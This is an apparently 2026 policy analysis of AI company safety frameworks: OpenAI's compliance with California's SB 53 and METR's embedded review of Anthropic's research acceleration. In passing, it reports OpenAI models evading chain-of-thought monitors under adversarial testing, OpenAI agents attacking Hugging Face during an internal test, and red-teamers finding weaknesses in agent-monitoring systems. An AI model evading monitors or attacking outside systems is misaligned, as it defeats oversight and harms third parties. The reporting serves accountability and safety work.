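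OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability, though it conceded that it had no robust test for this. In the same card, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work.

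The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding appears to be public. The good-faith exemption would not settle the matter, because it protects statements, not failures to follow the framework.

The Midas Project could make this allegation in a few days, without a leak or a subpoena, because the sentence in the framework specifies a trigger (the High classification), an action (a set of safeguards) and a setting (wide internal use). OpenAI confirmed the High classification in its system card and described what its safeguards lacked. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate protections for internal use", the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the system card with.

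### Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it named as its SB 53 framework. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which run from 1 to 3.

The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told them it was confident that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer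 document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

This allegation is weaker than the first if it rests on the framework alone. In the framework, OpenAI promises to record the results of its assessments in a model report and to publish "details" in system cards or other reports, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.

SB 53 makes the case stronger because it requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments carried out under its framework and their results. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the risk of losing control of a model. If it did this for Astra, it had to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it may not have followed its framework. Its best defence is probably that most of its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" and that the safety tests in the Astra card are the summary.

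Readers can work out a tier for two of the four categories. The definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence is almost identical to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, belongs in Tier 3. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons also reuse the older thresholds. Harmful manipulation has no tiers and is not one of the dangers in California's definition.

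The main gap concerns loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold of its own. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to try. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI didn't publish a tier for Astra, so readers can't tell whether it considered these results enough for Tier 2.

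No official finding on this allegation appears to be public either, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other laws.

### OpenAI's two frameworks compared

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four differences. The coalition overlaps with the critics in the Codex case, since Calvin is one of the five people who signed its report, but anyone can check the list against the two frameworks.

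| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Are the critics right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule to halt development; no deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | Yes |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it warranted and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Partly, because OpenAI decides in both cases |
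| The Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards; company leaders make the final decision | Makes recommendations; readers must consult the older framework for details | Largely |
| Models that OpenAI does not release | Covers major internal agents and models that may reach the Critical level during development | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight | Yes |

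The difference over unreleased models matters most in practice. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the framework it wrote for California might barely have applied to that model.

Another important difference, missing from the critics' list, is that the Preparedness Framework specifies safeguards for each threshold, while the newer framework lists none for its tiers. Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI has committed to different measures for each tier, but OpenAI says only that it tailors its measures to the model and its deployment, so an outsider who learned that a model was in Tier 3 still could not tell what the company had to do.

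In other respects the newer framework is stricter. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds manipulation and makes loss of control a separate category, and OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days. "Watered-down" therefore fits what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model, but not the range of dangers the framework covers.

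### Does liability make companies promise less?

The missing halt rule is what we would expect if OpenAI promised less once California could fine it for breaking its commitments. But those commitments had many loopholes before SB 53 became law. The April 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

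European rules also shaped the newer document, which serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on that code. The template covers risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance in the same order as OpenAI's framework. Some of the differences may therefore come from OpenAI following a European outline rather than from lawyers removing promises.

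The fines are too small to give a large AI developer much reason to follow its framework. If the attorney general proved three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A company might worry more about an investigation, or about customers and shareholders citing a breach in their own lawsuits.

The comparison of OpenAI's two frameworks also can't show what OpenAI would have written in 2026 without SB 53. The claim is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by counting the sentences that state a clear trigger and action in several companies' frameworks before and after January 2026, and comparing large developers with companies too small to be subject to the law's main duties.

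OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework online, but it is now less clear that the law binds OpenAI to it. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate this requirement. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies, because it covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

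OpenAI found in August that Astra might be Critical. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August without having updated the Preparedness Framework, which contained no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had announced new safeguards ten days earlier, and the halt rule does not specify where the company must set them out. The attorney general would first have to decide whether the announcement satisfied the halt rule, and then whether the rule was enforceable.

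California could remove the second doubt by treating every catastrophic-risk policy a developer publishes as part of its framework. Some companies might then withdraw their voluntary policies, which would be a loss because the Midas Project's strongest allegation depended on one.

### "Trust but verify"

California can settle some of these questions as it puts the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises the state on how to do this. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state's policy before SB 53 passed. Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims.

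Singer and colleagues argue that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues highlight three early choices that will affect how California manages these risks for years.

SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers determine which companies it covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change those definitions. The department must also consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a definition applies, because outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a company used.

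For outside checking, the most important choice is how much detail a framework must contain. The Codex sentence was detailed enough for a watchdog to use, but the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets the developer decide when the promise applies. SB 53 does not expressly authorize any agency to require more precise wording, so California would probably need an amendment or a court ruling to get it.

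The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of them without names. Because so few companies train frontier models, the office may have to leave out the most useful details to keep the companies anonymous.

Singer and colleagues also want California to build its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is sensible because the law currently relies much more on trust than on verification. The state mostly receives summaries that the developers write themselves. The attorney general can investigate, but he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

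Several contributors have changed jobs since working on the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't discredit the advice, but two contributors now work for companies it would affect.

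### Europe, New York and Illinois

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who do send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. EU officials may learn more than the public does in California, but a group like the Midas Project could not check a confidential report against the developer's promises.

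The code also requires developers to keep their reports up to date. OpenAI says this means it will revise a report if it has good reason to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, and will consider revising the reports on its most capable models every six months. It can skip the six-monthly revision if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI released new models in September, October and November 2026, so it could use this exception often.

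According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that New York's RAISE Act, while still a proposal, had a narrower standard for liability than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk. A developer that operates in all three states has good reason to write one framework for all of them, so the level of detail that California accepts could become the standard elsewhere.

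## METR and Anthropic: checking a risk report from inside the company

California's officials mostly read what developers write about their own risks. In autumn 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR could compare Anthropic's public account with the company's internal data. It found that Anthropic's research was speeding up more than the company had told the public in August. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before METR published its findings, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

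### What Anthropic's policy requires

One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps more than the last in building the next one, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the company has safeguards ready. Anthropic set the threshold at "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. It applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

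Crossing a threshold used to have stricter consequences. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. By 2025, it also required stronger protection against theft for any model that could bring about dramatic acceleration. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It said it would instead delay development if it had a clear lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. A company in a close race may never meet both conditions. Anthropic therefore doesn't automatically have to stop training when a model crosses the threshold, but mainly has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

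It does this in risk reports, which it publishes every few months. Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of starting to use certain new models internally. An outside reader argued in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* that the company had missed this deadline for Claude Mythos.

The policy became harder to check when it switched from requiring a pause to requiring an explanation. An outsider with the right records could have tested the old promise by checking whether training had continued without the required safeguards. Checking a risk report takes expertise as well as records, because the outsider has to judge whether an argument is sound.

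### The February and August risk reports

METR (2026) had already criticized the first risk report, from February 2026, in a review published that May. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

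Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure how much better a new model was.

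Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. A doubling would have meant crossing the threshold.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR could read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

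The August report was still fairly candid in other respects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the security blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. For example, Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse.

### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work. By comparison, METR received the full version of an earlier Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 3 March and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) nine days later.

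Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR:

- benchmark scores for models it had not released;
- data on training compute (computing power) and on how efficiently the company used it;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them;
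- counts of code written and of money spent on AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. They probably knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, but METR depended on them to explain much of what it saw.

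### How METR estimated the speed of progress

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast the number had risen for Anthropic's models since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before. With invented figures, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is

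19 / 10 = 1.9.

METR's result was also 1.9, which means that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The table gives METR's main estimates and one that Anthropic had published earlier.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
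| The same index with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they should have, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the older scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration isn't real. In the invented example, an earlier rate of 13 points a year instead of 10 would reduce the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

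The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a known answer. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, could be much slower.

The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on GitHub, where AI raised developers'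 commits far more than their releases.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

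### Whether the August report was wrong

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

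The two organisations were partly measuring different things. Anthropic's sentence in August used a counterfactual, the pace of research without AI. METR's 1.9 uses a baseline, the pace before October 2025. A rough calculation shows the difference. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 20% × 0.9 = 1.18,

and AI multiplied that pace by

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

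By this method, AI's own contribution would reach a factor of two only if the total acceleration were about 2.7. But the calculation ignores the help Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025, so it underestimates how much faster research is with AI than without it. Anthropic's sentence may therefore have been literally true in August.

METR's criticism still holds, because readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2". Both describe a central estimate just below two, but "not yet" suggests that Anthropic was well short of a threshold it privately thought it might have passed.

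### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from its current models.

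The policy allows this because expected acceleration counts. It is the more cautious reading, since a company that waited for proof of a doubling might get it only after the danger had arrived. But the wording also lets Anthropic avoid saying that its August assessment was wrong. Expectations are harder to check than measurements, and outsiders can't see Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had promised on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis. The analysis would cover the speed of Anthropic's progress, where the company stood against its policy, and new safety measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It would be the natural place to give the forecast in numbers, so that readers could later compare it with what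 happened.

### What Anthropic redacted, and what readers can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and share its broadest conclusions about risk.

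Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and increase the risk. This is a serious argument, since a technique that doubled Anthropic's pace would presumably help its competitors too. He also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was weeks from a share offering. Outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company's lead.

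| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about 1.9 times as fast | The arithmetic, and the scores of released models | The scores of models that Anthropic has not released |
| Training compute is not the cause | Very little; outsiders can only estimate compute | Anthropic's records and METR's reading of them |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Nothing directly | METR's judgement |
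| No clear bottleneck in the next 12 months | Whether progress has slowed by November 2027 | The analysis of each bottleneck, which Anthropic redacted |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public sentence against the private passages that METR could quote | The rest of the private version |

Unreleased models matter most for the main estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument fails once the newer internal models are included, but only METR and Anthropic can test those models.

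METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same data might have reached a different number.

To let someone else check without informing its rivals, Anthropic could give the full report to a government body under confidentiality, or have a second evaluator repeat the analysis without seeing METR's answer. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company. SB 53 already requires Anthropic to send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to California, so a confidential channel exists, though the summaries need not contain METR's evidence.

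### Four degrees of access

METR saw far more than most outside reviewers do. The table sets its work beside more common kinds of review.

| Access | Who has it | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anyone | Whether a company has changed or contradicted its promises | Whether its statements are true |
| Released models | Anyone with an account | How the product behaves | Unreleased models and internal use |
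| Models before release | Government institutes and invited evaluators | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Most internal records and decisions |
| Embedded assessment | A few invited evaluators | Whether claims match internal data | Whatever the company withholds |

Reviews of public documents cost little and require no permission. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI came from such a review, as did the outside reader's questions about Anthropic's 30-day deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. Such grades and the transparency scores that Stanford publishes can embarrass a company into disclosing more, but a reviewer with only documents can't catch a false statement that the company makes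 consistently.

Anyone can test a released model, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens, but by then the public is already using it. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, cyberattacks and long unsupervised tasks, among other things. The US and British governments also have institutes that test models before release. These institutes do not need the developer's money, but if the developer has no legal duty to cooperate, it decides which version they test and for how long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* calls government testing broken.

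Testing a model before release also does not cover what a company does with models it never releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the acceleration at Anthropic depends on internal models, so an evaluator could have foreseen either problem only from inside the company.

### AVERI's assurance levels

"Independent review" can mean an afternoon spent with a chatbot or eleven weeks spent with a company's training records. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is.

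At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers do today. Levels 2 and 3 give them progressively more access and reduce their reliance on the company's word. At level 4, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, which is the kind of assurance countries would want before relying on a treaty. AVERI recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

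METR's assessment seems closer to level 2 than to level 4, although it does not fit neatly on this scale. METR had unusually deep access and reported no sign that Anthropic had misled it. But the work lasted eleven weeks and relied on data that Anthropic had selected and explained, so METR could hardly have ruled out being misled.

### Evaluators with office space

Anthropic has since changed its terms and begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

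McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the study of research speed, which began earlier, and the difference in publication rights is large.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed | Sensitive research data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
| Lowest tier, currently SecureBio | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
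| Middle tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public |
| Highest tier, currently METR's team of six | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

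The highest tier's terms are considerably better for the public, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only require redactions in narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists model architecture as one of these categories. METR's next report will show how narrow the categories are in practice. If Anthropic treats most facts about training efficiency as details of model architecture, the public may again get the conclusions without the evidence.

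The six evaluators also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The arrangement is a real improvement, but it covers a small part of one company's work.

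### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

In November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people who run them. Goodfire and Transluce build tools for examining what happens inside a model. The four organisations have the skills to investigate why OpenAI's agents behave as they do, which an ordinary capability test would not explain.

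OpenAI had already let outsiders test one of its safeguards, the system that monitors its internal agents. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, finished three weeks of trying to get past it and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In March, a METR employee had found new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring, also in three weeks. Such exercises are probably the most useful thing an embedded evaluator can do in a short time, because the company can confirm and fix the weaknesses they reveal. They would also help to test OpenAI's claim, made before the Hugging Face attack, that it monitored its models robustly.

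Publication rights were the main dispute at both companies. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters later reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Deciding what to publish is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, such as the amount of computing power a company gives agents to improve its next model.

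On 14 October, METR published its own demands that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. The interviews matter most in a case like the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who could privately ask OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue after the June alert might learn more than from any log.

The developers also have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that works inside several competing companies will be an attractive target.

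### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic sensibly says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than most. It relies on donations, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and takes no payment from AI companies. It does accept free use of models from the developers it has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data for the assessment.

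Other evaluators have closer ties to the industry. Faculty, which will test Anthropic's models, belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that helps its clients adopt Claude. Goodfire, a private company, is one of OpenAI's evaluators, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Neither tie proves bias, but readers should see both disclosed alongside the findings.

An evaluator can depend on a company for access even if the company doesn't pay it. METR can study Anthropic's internal models only while Anthropic invites it, and a company that disliked one report could choose a more lenient evaluator for the next. So far METR has not acted as if it feared losing access. It criticised the February risk report, was invited back, and published an unwelcome finding about the August report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It would be a stronger safeguard if a regulator, or a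 fund that several developers pay into, chose the evaluator.

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, but they have accounting standards, licences and legal liability. AI evaluators have almost none of this. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. By contrast, Ernst & Young could check Alphabet's electricity use because the megawatt-hour is a standard unit.

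This is a strong reason to publish evidence as well as verdicts. If the methods are immature, other researchers need to see the data to find the mistakes. METR could not include most of the data in its November report.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, according to UA.News. A month later, Anthropic presented its agreement with METR as part of the same effort.

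Because the accord is a pledge rather than a law, it carries no fines, and President Trump's administration has generally encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A company could probably satisfy the words "partner with" by hiring one small firm to review one chapter of one report and approve every sentence before publication. Anthropic's lowest tier works much like this and its highest tier is very different, but either would fulfill a promise to have evaluators.

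For now, publicity is the main means of enforcement, though courts might offer another. If a company claimed to have independent evaluators but secretly controlled their findings, a state could try to treat the claim as deceptive, as California has done with OpenAI's assurances about its tests. A company that never found an evaluator would be harder to sue. The pledge would be much easier to check if each signatory named its evaluators by a set date, stated what they could see and publish, and used a common scale such as AVERI's.

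### Few evaluators look at social outcomes

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks. Faster progress may lead to better medicines or to worse cyberattacks, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them. SecureBio's review and the tests of monitoring systems relate more directly to possible harm, but they examine threats and safeguards. None of these evaluators is trying to find out whether Claude or ChatGPT has changed anyone's health, income or learning.

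They could help by checking OpenAI's detector of mental distress, or Claude's sorting of conversations for the Economic Index. Both checks would require access to what users write, under strict privacy rules. At Anthropic, customer data is one of the few things that even METR's embedded team can't see.
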